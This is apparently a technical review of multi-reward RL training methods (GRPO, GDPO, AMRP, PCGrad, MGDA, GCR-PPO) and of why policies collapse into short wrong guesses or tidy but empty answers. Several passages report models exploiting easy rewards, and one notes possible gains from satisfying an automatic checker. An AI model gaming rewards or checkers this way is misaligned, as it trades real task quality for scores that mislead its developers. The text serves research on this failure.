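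For the case where no response can earn both rewards, Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be before the policy stops producing correct answers. The table gives the largest safe ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight for two starting policies. One gave 85% probability to the correctness action and 5% to the brevity action, and the other gave them 10% and 60%.

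| ρ | No division by standard deviation | GRPO, start favours correctness | GRPO, start favours brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the weights safer on easy problems and less safe on hard ones. At ρ = 0.2 or below, every ratio tested under GRPO, down to 1/1000, led to the brevity action from either starting point. Without the division, the policy keeps to correctness as long as the ratio is below ρ. A training set with some very hard problems may therefore have no safe weight under GRPO.

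Li and colleagues' weight sweep on the 1.7B model is consistent with this. They rewarded negative answers with auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 when only correctness was rewarded. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports collapse by step 800 even with a length penalty thirty times weaker than the signal for a correct answer.

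With the same reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave the 4B model a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it got from correctness alone, but gave the 1.7B model only 0.040. Only 4% of the 4B model's answers were negative. The 4B model started with slightly lower accuracy, so starting accuracy can't explain the difference. But it learned more from correctness training, reaching 50% accuracy while the 1.7B model reached 31%. As it improved, fewer of its groups would have lacked a correct answer, so the small weight would have worked as intended more often. The difference could also be luck, since there was only one run per model. The same weights failed on both models when the auxiliary reward was brevity.

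A direct test would repeat the runs weighted 0.9 and 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. If erasure is the cause, correctness should degrade only on the hardest problems. Li and colleagues ran GRPO without this division only with equal weights, which should fail anyway according to their theorem.

### Did the collapsed models maximise their own reward?

The average rewards in the first results table make it possible to score each trained policy on each weighted sum, including sums it was not trained on.

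| Policy (4B, brevity reward) | Equal sum | 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the equal sum | 1.207 | 0.286 |
| Trained on 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.200 | 0.280 |
| Trained with TAG | 1.143 | 0.465 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.702 | 0.473 |

The collapsed policy scores higher on the equal sum than both of the policies that most people would prefer, so the fault was in the objective, not the optimiser. The result is even clearer in the equal-sum run with negative answers, where the policy scores 1.034, compared with 0.542 for correctness alone.

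The run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed differently. It scored 0.280 on its own objective, while the correctness-only policy, which never received the brevity reward, scored 0.473. On the 1.7B model with negative answers, the corresponding scores were 0.124 and 0.283. The objective gives the better policy the higher score, but training failed to maximise it. Erased weights could cause this, because GRPO's updates would then no longer follow the nominal weights.

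Even the equal-sum policy is probably not the best possible one. The TAG model gives a correct answer in under 200 tokens 33.2% of the time. A model that reasoned the same way but wrote down its best guess when it neared the 200-token limit would always give a short response and would be right at least 33.2% of the time, so its rewards would sum to at least 1.332. That policy would dominate the nine-token guesses on both rewards. Nobody has trained it, but it seems well within the model's abilities.

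A similar collapse occurred in a second family of models when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on easier problems with a limit of 128 tokens. The equal-sum run learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, at or above its starting level of 0.551. Another run used LSC, which adds the logarithms of two transformed rewards. When both rewards are 0 or 1, LSC's score is a rescaled version of the plain sum, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either. Yet the LSC run collapsed to bare answers, with an accuracy of 0.26 to 0.29. Because the two objectives were equivalent, the difference must come from chance or some other detail of the runs, and the equal sum did not make collapse inevitable for this model.

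A policy that has collapsed may be unable to recover. In a run with a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on brevity fell to zero about twenty steps after the share of short answers passed 50%, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. When nearly every attempt is a guess, the groups contain no worked solutions for GRPO to reinforce.

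A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, recovered, but not permanently, when trained on the equal sum with a brevity limit of 512 tokens. Its median response shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then grew again and oscillated for the rest of the run. Its final accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.663 for TAG. This is the closest case here to two rewards alternating under fixed weights. Li and colleagues describe the oscillation but don't give its size or timing, so it is hard to tell whether overshoot or sampling noise caused it.

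### Accuracy, format and length

Yuan and colleagues found a similar collapse with rewards that were less artificial. In their equal-weight run on mathematics, accuracy dropped to 0.090 by step 40. Over the last five of those steps, the sum of the format and length rewards rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

Yuan and colleagues argue that summing the rewards loses information, which lets the easier rewards improve first, until wrong but tidy responses dominate the samples. After that, few groups contain a correct answer to learn from. They call this shortcut lock-in, and it resembles the failure to recover in the Lagrangian run.

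Responses of up to 2,800 tokens earned the full length reward, which then fell linearly to zero at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped. The format reward required a section of reasoning followed by an answer, each with its own opening and closing tags. A response cut off at 3,000 tokens lost the format and length rewards and usually the accuracy reward too. The rewards therefore favored shortening responses that ran too long. Response lengths collapsed even though there was no direct incentive to shorten a correct 2,000-token solution.

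Their method, AMRP, recalculates the weights from three signals. For reward i, let μᵢ be a running average of its score, μ̄ the mean of those averages across all the rewards, σᵢ the running standard deviation of its score across responses, and Δᵢ the latest change in μᵢ. Then

- shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μᵢ))
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + λσᵢ/(μᵢ + ε)
- progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−k_pΔᵢ)

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive and rises with x. The constants k_s and k_p set how sharply the weights respond, λ scales the volatility term, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A reward's weight is proportional to the product SᵢVᵢPᵢ, and with three rewards the weights add up to 3.

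At step 40, accuracy averaged roughly 0.09, and format and length averaged roughly 0.94 each. If we ignore any recent changes and use the settings for mathematics (k_s = 5 and λ = 1), the shortfall signal raises the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other rewards by a factor of about 13, and the volatility signal raises it by a further factor of 3.3. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.87, and format and length get about 0.065 each, so AMRP is close to training on accuracy alone.

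For a reward of 0 or 1, the volatility signal acts as a second measure of shortfall, because the ratio σ/μ equals √((1 − p)/p), which depends only on the average reward p. The progress signal is weak at the default settings, where a fall of 0.03 in one step raises it only from 0.69 to 0.77.

On Qwen3-4B, AMRP scored 23 points higher than the fixed-weight run on accuracy and 24 points lower on format. Much of the drop in format seems to be a side effect of longer reasoning. On AIME, accuracy rose from 6.8 to 32.0 while format fell from 93.4 to 42.7. Yuan and colleagues explain that responses to harder problems more often reach the token limit before closing their tags.

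The AMRP paper reports no run trained on accuracy alone, so part of the gain may come from giving accuracy most of the weight. It is also hard to tell which signal matters. Removing any one of them lowered AMRP's accuracy by about four points, but the main results come from single runs. Accuracy was 56.3 with λ at 0, 54.5 at 0.5, 60.7 at 1 and 57.0 at 2, an irregular pattern that suggests several points of noise. AIME counts for a third of the average and has only 30 distinct problems. Still, every AMRP setting tested beat the fixed equal weights by at least 16 points.

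Changing the fixed weights also helped. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, the model scored 45.9 on accuracy, 97.2 on format and 97.1 on length, beating the equal-weight run on all three. Unlike the 4B equal-sum run on brevity, the equal-weight run therefore did worse at its own objective than another run with fixed weights. Yuan and colleagues didn't try weights that favored accuracy more strongly, so it's unclear how much of AMRP's lead better fixed weights could have closed.

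The training algorithm also mattered. With PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the baseline, equal fixed weights left accuracy at 54.3, close to the starting model's 55.9. But format rose only from 25.6 to 53.5, so PPO may have avoided the collapse partly by learning the easy rewards more slowly.

The fixed sum raised all three measures on DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started with much lower accuracy than Qwen3-4B and had less accuracy to lose from shorter, tidier answers. Learning to finish a response in the required form could even have helped it. On AIME, however, its accuracy fell from 0.6 to zero.

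### When the same two rewards cooperate on one task and compete on another

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using two equally weighted rewards. One reward measured correctness and the other measured how well the citations supported the answer. The questions came from ASQA and ELI5.

| Model and training | ASQA correctness | ASQA citations | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citations |
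|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 52.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed weights | 58.8 | 82.8 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMRP | 63.9 | 89.6 | 23.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 45.8 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed weights | 60.0 | 90.3 | 14.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMRP | 66.1 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 77.0 |

With fixed weights, both rewards rose on ASQA, but on ELI5 correctness fell as citations improved. Whether two rewards compete can therefore depend on the task, even when the weights are the same. In one example of the shortcut, the retrieved documents named the right answer, Rob Davies. The model cited the relevant document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave his name.

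AMRP beat the fixed sum on both rewards in all four comparisons, so a trade-off between them is probably avoidable. But Yuan and colleagues tuned AMRP's settings for each task, while the fixed runs used only one set of weights. Llama's ELI5 correctness rose threefold, but an automatic checker supplied both the training reward and the test score, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy the checker rather than from better answers.

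The rewards did not compete when they were closely related. For open-ended questions, a single reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the three scores were highly correlated. Equal fixed weights raised Qwen3-4B's average helpfulness from 55.1 to 78.5, correctness from 55.3 to 77.2 and coherence from 63.4 to 81.0. AMRP's averages were each less than a point higher than those with fixed weights.

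## Normalising each reward separately before adding

Developers who train on several rewards with GRPO usually add the rewards first and then standardise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this order discards information and makes training less stable. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within its group and then adds the results.

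### What GRPO loses by adding first

Suppose two rewards are each 0 or 1, both have a weight of 1, and the model makes two attempts at a prompt. The table shows each attempt as a pair of rewards.

| Two attempts | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

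Under GRPO, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. An attempt that earns both rewards gets no stronger a push than an attempt that earns one. Under GDPO its advantage is twice as large. (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 when they compute the variance, so their figures are 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.)

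For output j on prompt i, GDPO computes

A_k(i, j) = (r_k(i, j) − mean_k(i)) / std_k(i), for each reward k

A(i, j) = w₁A₁(i, j) + w₂A₂(i, j)

Â(i, j) = (A(i, j) − mean_batch) / (std_batch + ε)

The first line uses the mean and standard deviation over the outputs for one prompt. The last line uses those of all the combined advantages in the training batch. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Since each prompt's advantages already average zero, the batch-level step only divides them all by the same number, which stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards.

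GRPO loses information about how much one prompt counts relative to another. It would still rank attempts worth 0, 1 and 2 correctly if they appeared in the same group. When both rewards vary within a group and have weights of 1, the mean squared advantage under GDPO is 2 + 2ρ before the batch-level step, where ρ is the correlation between the rewards. Under GRPO it is always 1. GDPO therefore learns most from prompts where the same outputs do well on both rewards.

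*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that GRPO is also sensitive to small differences in total reward when the differences in the individual rewards nearly cancel. If two attempts score (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.92), their totals are 1.00 and 1.02. GRPO turns that gap of 0.02 into advantages of −1 and +1, while GDPO gives both attempts an advantage of zero.

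Liu and colleagues support their argument by counting the distinct sets of advantages that different reward combinations can produce, and GDPO produces many more than GRPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to continuous rewards for image captions, where GRPO cannot distinguish any two combinations with the same total. The count is a weak argument for GDPO, though, because within any one group GDPO still reduces each output's rewards to a single weighted sum, and outputs with different rewards can still tie. GDPO changes the rate at which one reward trades against the other.

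### How fixed weights start to move

That rate depends on the spread of each reward. Dividing reward k by its standard deviation σ_k gives it an effective weight of w_k/σ_k within the group. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive how much an output's advantage changes when its own score on reward k changes slightly:

(w_k/σ_k) · (1 − 1/n − A_k²/n)

Here n is the number of outputs in the group, and the second factor accounts for the output's own effect on the group's mean and spread.

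This makes GDPO useful when rewards have very different scales, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for that case. It can also help when one reward is rare. In the remainder problem at the start, one attempt was right and long, two were short wrong guesses, and one was wrong and long. GRPO gave the right answer and both guesses +0.58 each. GDPO gives the right answer +0.73 and each guess +0.42, because correct answers are rarer in that group than short ones.

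The effect reverses once nearly all attempts are short. Suppose seven of eight attempts are short and four are correct, including the one long attempt. Both weights are 1, and the GDPO figures leave out the batch-level step.

| Attempt | Number | From correctness | From brevity | GDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 3 | +1.00 | +0.38 | +1.38 | +1.29 |
| Wrong and short | 4 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −0.62 | −0.77 |
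| Correct and long | 1 | +1.00 | −2.65 | −1.65 | −0.77 |

GDPO penalises the long correct answer more than twice as heavily as a wrong one. The standard deviation is 0.50 for correctness and 0.33 for brevity, so brevity has 1.5 times the effective weight of correctness. If the long answer had been short, brevity would not have varied and its effective weight would have been zero. As the policy learns to produce short answers, long ones become rare, so the brevity reward acts through a few large penalties.

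A graded reward can behave worse. If the length scores in a group all lie between 0.990 and 1.000, standardising stretches those differences to the same size as the differences between right and wrong answers. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes similar stretching under ordinary GRPO. Standardising also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the gradient estimate, and this bound quadruples when the spread of a prompt's rewards halves.

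### Tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first compared the two orders on tool use, where a model must call the right functions with the right parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The scores below are from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and are averaged over five runs.

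| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Ordinary GRPO on the fixed sum improved both objectives, and GDPO improved them a little more. Competitive degradation occurred only in the run without the division, where accuracy rose while correct formatting disappeared.

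The larger range of the correctness reward can't fully explain that failure, since both versions of GRPO rank the attempts within a group identically. A likelier cause is the groups in which only the format varied. If one attempt in four has the right format, its advantage is 1.73 when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and 0.75 when it doesn't. This rescaling can cancel a small weight on brevity, but here it may have kept formatting from failing.

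The mathematics runs used one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was 0 or 1, and the two had equal weight. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows the average over five test sets and lists one of them, AIME, separately.

| Model and training | Mean accuracy | AIME accuracy | Over the limit (mean) |
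|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, none | 51.7% | 29.8% | 63.1% |
| GRPO | 51.8% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| GDPO | 55.0% | 29.4% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, none | 68.0% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 68.3% | 50.2% | 0.9% |
| GDPO | 68.8% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, none | 71.8% | 63.7% | 33.4% |
| GRPO | 70.6% | 54.6% | 1.2% |
| GDPO | 70.9% | 56.9% | 0.3% |

On the smallest model, GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives in every test set, so the GRPO result was dominated. On the two larger models, the difference in mean accuracy was half a point or less, and there were no repeated runs to show how much of it was chance. AIME accuracy fell with both methods on all three models, though it fell less with GDPO.

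The training curves for the 1.5B model show two different problems. Under both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, which looks like competition between the rewards. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to decline again, which Liu and colleagues call a partial training collapse. The average length reward was still close to its maximum and the longest responses were getting longer, so correctness was not being traded for brevity. The weighted sum, which GRPO is meant to maximise, was also falling.

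Liu and colleagues next lowered the length weight on the 7B model from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They conclude that changing weights is unreliable, because the share of responses over the limit barely moved until the weight reached 0.25. But AIME accuracy under GRPO rose with each reduction, from 50.2% to 51.2%, 52.1% and 53.3%. Lowering the weight to 0.25 was enough for GRPO to match the mean accuracy of equal-weight GDPO, 68.8%, although 2.1% of its responses were over the limit, compared with 0.2% for GDPO.

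Changing the reward helped more. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised mean accuracy under GDPO to 70.4% and AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4% on AIME. About 5% of responses exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same gated reward reached 68.3% mean accuracy, with 11% of responses over the limit. Standardising the rewards separately added about two points of accuracy with the gated reward and half a point without it.

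In the code experiments, DeepSeek-R1-7B trained for 400 steps on 24,000 problems. One reward was the share of tests passed, and the other was a length reward available only to programs that passed every test. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of tests passed rose from 37.5% to 60.9% under GRPO and 63.4% under GDPO, and about 12% of responses exceeded the length limit under each method. With a third reward for programs that ran without errors, both methods passed 62% of tests, but GDPO had fewer faulty programs (12.8% against 14.2%) and fewer overlong responses (12.1% against 15.5%). Every measure improved on the starting model, so the fixed sum did not cause competitive degradation here either.

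### Discarding outputs whose rewards disagree

GDPO still adds a positive advantage on one reward to a negative advantage on another, the same cancellation that Huang and colleagues blamed in image training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, discard such outputs before the update. Their hard filter keeps an output only if all its non-zero advantages have the same sign. A softer version keeps it if

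|w₁A₁ + w₂A₂| / (|w₁A₁| + |w₂A₂|) > τ

With a threshold τ of 0.5, an output with two opposing advantages survives only if the larger is more than three times the smaller in magnitude after weighting. With a threshold of 0.8, it must be more than nine times the smaller. GD²PO also multiplies each prompt's update by the share of its outputs that survive. If half survive, each of them counts half as much.

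In the eight-attempt example, the hard filter removes the harsh penalty on the long correct answer. It also removes the four wrong short answers, which training should discourage. In the remainder problem, it discards the two guesses and the right answer, leaving only the long wrong attempt to discourage. On a task where no response yet earns both rewards, the filter leaves nothing to reinforce.

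The filter can also waste a lot of computation, since even unrelated rewards often disagree. The share of conflicting outputs fell quickly for some models in tool training, but conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training.

The gains are modest. The entries below show the hard filter's scores on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, with rewards for correct tool calls and for longer reasoning. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

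| Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 | 53.0 ± 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2 ± 1.0 | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 | 58.8 ± 5.0 |

The length reward was at least 0.99 out of 1 for every method, so the filter did not raise correctness by sacrificing length. But on each model, the filter's lead in correctness over the better baseline is smaller than its standard deviation. With a format reward added, GDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on the smallest model and 3.8 on the largest, and the soft filter added another 0.7 and 2.1 points, respectively.

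The hard filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on helpfulness and harmlessness from 5.60 under GDPO to 5.70, with gains on both rewards. The same reward models supplied the training signal and the test scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a run that discarded the same number of outputs at random, which would test whether disagreement was the right criterion for filtering.

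In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking on mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on correctness and a length reward that reached zero at 2,048 tokens. Mean accuracy on four test sets fell from 47.8% to 33.2% under GRPO, 42.6% under GDPO and 39.5% under GD²PO. GDPO clearly did better than GRPO, which adds the rewards before normalising, since its responses were also shorter (487 tokens against 834). However, GDPO still reduced accuracy by five points, and GD²PO's filter reduced it by three more.

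### When an easy reward still wins

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to rewards that keep their influence after the model already earns nearly all of them. They multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the possible reward the model already earns. If the model earns 95% of the length reward and 50% of the correctness reward, and γ is 0.75, the weight on length falls to about 18% of the weight on correctness. This change raised accuracy to 49.9%, slightly above the starting model, with responses averaging 856 tokens.

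Jiang and colleagues found a more severe failure. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with an accuracy reward and a length limit, and compared adding the rewards before standardising with two versions of standardising each reward before adding.

| Training | 4B: accuracy | 4B: within limit | 8B: accuracy | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
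| Accuracy alone | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Add, then standardise | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Standardise, then add | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

Normalising before adding, rather than after, made almost no difference, but GDPO lost about half of each starting model's accuracy. As Jiang and colleagues describe the methods, GDPO differs from the row above it only in the batch-level step. That step can make updates much larger. For example, if one output in 25 has an advantage of ±1 and the rest have zero, it multiplies the non-zero advantages by five. But Liu and colleagues reported that runs without the step sometimes failed to converge, so its effect probably depends on the task and settings.

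DVAO, the best method in the table, replaces each weight w_k with one proportional to w_kσ_k. Multiplying a standardised reward by its standard deviation undoes the standardising, so the advantage becomes

A = [w₁(r₁ − mean₁) + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)] / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂)

DVAO's numerator is the weighted sum minus its mean, so within a group it ranks outputs exactly as GRPO does. It differs only in its denominator, which is never smaller than GRPO's. Its results suggest that the size of the updates mattered more in these runs than whether the rewards were standardised before or after adding.

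Standardising each reward separately also failed to protect correctness from the easiest rewards. Huang and colleagues were already doing this when their equal-weight image run collapsed. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which sums separately standardised rewards, on Qwen3-4B. They found that pass@4 was 0.217 when a brevity reward was added to correctness, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone.

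A small calculation shows what separate standardising can fix. Suppose a policy has collapsed into short wrong guesses, and one of its n attempts at a prompt is a serious one. That attempt is always long, and it is correct with probability ρ. Let the weights be w_c for correctness and w_b for brevity, with w_c larger. The serious attempt's average advantage is

GRPO: √(n − 1) · (2ρ − 1)

Standardised separately: √(n − 1) · (ρw_c − w_b)

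The weights no longer appear in the GRPO formula, so on a problem with ρ = 0.3 and n = 8, GRPO discourages serious attempts (−1.06) however small the weight on brevity. With separate standardising and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is +0.45, so training encourages them. The batch-level step can't change the sign of this average.

With weights of 0.5 each, the average is −0.93, and it stays negative at any ρ below 1. Standardising each reward separately makes a small weight have an effect again, but it can't correct an objective that scores a guess as highly as a solution. It also works only if some attempts are serious. Li and colleagues ran MO-GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments don't test the case where it should help most.

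## Separate gradients for each reward in robot control and dialogue

Even when training standardises each reward separately, it still combines them into one advantage per output, and the model gets one gradient. Some researchers think training goes wrong at this step. In *ORPG*, for example, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute a gradient for each reward before deciding how to combine the gradients.

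Separating the gradients has little effect by itself, because adding them gives the same update as adding the advantages, except for differences caused by clipping. The benefit has to come from measuring the gradients' lengths and the angle between them, and then combining the gradients other than by simply adding them.

Clipping also works slightly differently when each reward has its own objective. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1.2 on one reward and −1.1 on the other, and training has already raised its probability past the clipping limit. If the advantages are added first, the total is +0.1 and clipping drops the token from the update. With separate clipped objectives, clipping drops only the positive part, and the negative part still lowers the token's probability.

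### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, in 2020 for models that learn several tasks at once. When the inner product g₁·g₂ is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the component that works against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁

It then adds g₁′ and g₂′. When the inner product is zero or positive, it adds the original gradients.

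In the earlier example, g₁ = (4, 0), g₂ = (−1, 1) and their inner product is −4, so

g₁′ = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g₂′ = (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1)

With both weights at ½, the update is (1, 1.5). J₁ rises at a rate of 4 per unit of step size and J₂ at 0.5. The plain sum raised J₁ at a rate of 6 and lowered J₂ at a rate of 1.

When two gradients conflict at an angle φ, PCGrad changes objective i at a rate of wᵢ|gᵢ|² sin²φ. This rate is never negative, so a small, exact step can't lower either objective, whatever the weights. This guarantee doesn't hold for three or more objectives, because removing one conflict can create another.

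Some methods give one objective priority and project only the other objective's gradient. If J₁ has priority in the example, the update is ½[(4, 0) + (0, 1)] = (2, 0.5). J₁ then rises at a rate of 8, but J₂ falls at a rate of 1.5, faster than under the plain sum. The projection removes the part of J₂'s gradient that would lower J₁, but J₁'s gradient is unchanged and still lowers J₂.

### The shortest combination of two gradients

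The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, searches for a direction that improves every objective. It computes nonnegative weights α₁ and α₂ that sum to 1 and minimize the length of the combined gradient α₁g₁ + α₂g₂. If the minimum length is zero, no direction improves both objectives to first order, and the policy is at a Pareto-stationary point. Otherwise, a small step along the combined gradient improves both.

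In the example, the weights are 3/13 and 10/13, so the combined gradient is (2/13, 10/13) and both objectives rise at a rate of 8/13. MGDA improves the two objectives at the same rate whenever both weights are above zero. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this equal rate holds back an objective with much left to gain when the other is nearly at its best.

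Their method, GAPO, adapts MGDA to language models by first dividing each gradient by the p-th power of its length. Each objective then improves in proportion to the p-th power of its gradient's length, so objectives with longer gradients improve faster. With two objectives and p = 1, the shortest combination of the rescaled gradients is always their average. Reward-Instruct used the same idea for images when it divided each reward's weight by its gradient length. With p = 2, GAPO moves in the same direction as equal-weight PCGrad whenever the two gradients conflict.

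The table compares these rules on the example, scaling every update to length 1.

| Rule | Direction | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ | Change in equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, equal weights | (3, 1) | 3.79 | −0.63 | 1.58 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 2.22 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| Projection, J₁ has priority | (4, 1) | 3.88 | −0.73 | 1.58 |
| Projection, J₂ has priority | (1, 3) | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
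| MGDA | (1, 5) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (1, 2.41) | 1.53 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts from the *Safe RLHF* data, with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Storing a full gradient for each objective would take too much memory, so they used only the gradients from the model's last layer. The angle between these could differ from the angle between the full gradients.

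| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Training on either reward alone badly lowered the score on the other, so these objectives compete on this data. GAPO improved both scores, and with p = 1 it beat MGDA on both. The same reward models were used for training and scoring, but GPT-4o, judging responses to separate prompts, also preferred the p = 1 model to the starting model on both qualities.

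Those results don't include a fixed weighted sum, which Li, Zhang and colleagues compared instead with P-GAPO. P-GAPO scales each gradient to length 1 and adds the scaled gradients with weights the user chooses. They trained both methods with the weight on helpfulness at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and the fixed sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. However, the same weight has a different meaning in each method, because P-GAPO applies it after removing the difference in gradient length. Part of P-GAPO's lead could therefore come from a better balance between the rewards, which a fixed sum with other weights would also have reached.

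### Putting a robot's task before smooth movement

Simulated robots usually learn from many rewards at once. Some measure performance on the task, such as walking at the right speed. Others, called regularisers, penalise things like high motor torque or joints near their limits. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding all these terms into one reward hides conflicts between them. Its method, GCR-PPO, modifies PPO.

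PPO trains an actor, which chooses the robot's movements, and a critic, which predicts future reward. An ordinary critic makes one prediction for the total. GCR-PPO's critic has a separate output for each reward term k, which predicts the discounted future value V_k of that term alone. After each movement from state s to state s′, the prediction error is

δ_k = r_k + γV_k(s′) − V_k(s)

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Adding up these errors over the following steps, with shrinking weights, gives an advantage A_k for each term. GCR-PPO subtracts the mean from each one and divides them all by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum:

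Â_k = (A_k − mean(A_k)) / std(A₁ + … + A_K)

The shared divisor preserves the relative sizes that the designer gave the terms, which standardising each term separately would remove.

GCR-PPO then computes a clipped objective and an actor gradient for each term. When a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, it projects only the regulariser's gradient. It treats two conflicting task terms or two conflicting regularisers equally, as PCGrad does. It then sums the resulting gradients to update the actor.

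Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 tasks from IsaacLab, a robot simulator, using ten random seeds per task. They also counted the pairs of reward terms whose gradients were more than 90° apart. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | PPO reward | GCR-PPO reward | Average conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 64.2 | 64.9 | 0.15 |
| Unitree Go2, walking on rough ground | 36.8 | 36.3 | 0.45 |
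| Ant | 195.1 | 197.5 | 2.49 |
| Humanoid | 276.6 | 329.8 | 3.13 |
| Turning a cube with an Allegro hand | 167.7 | 174.8 | 4.55 |
| Digit, walking and handling objects | 23.5 | 33.1 | 30.71 |

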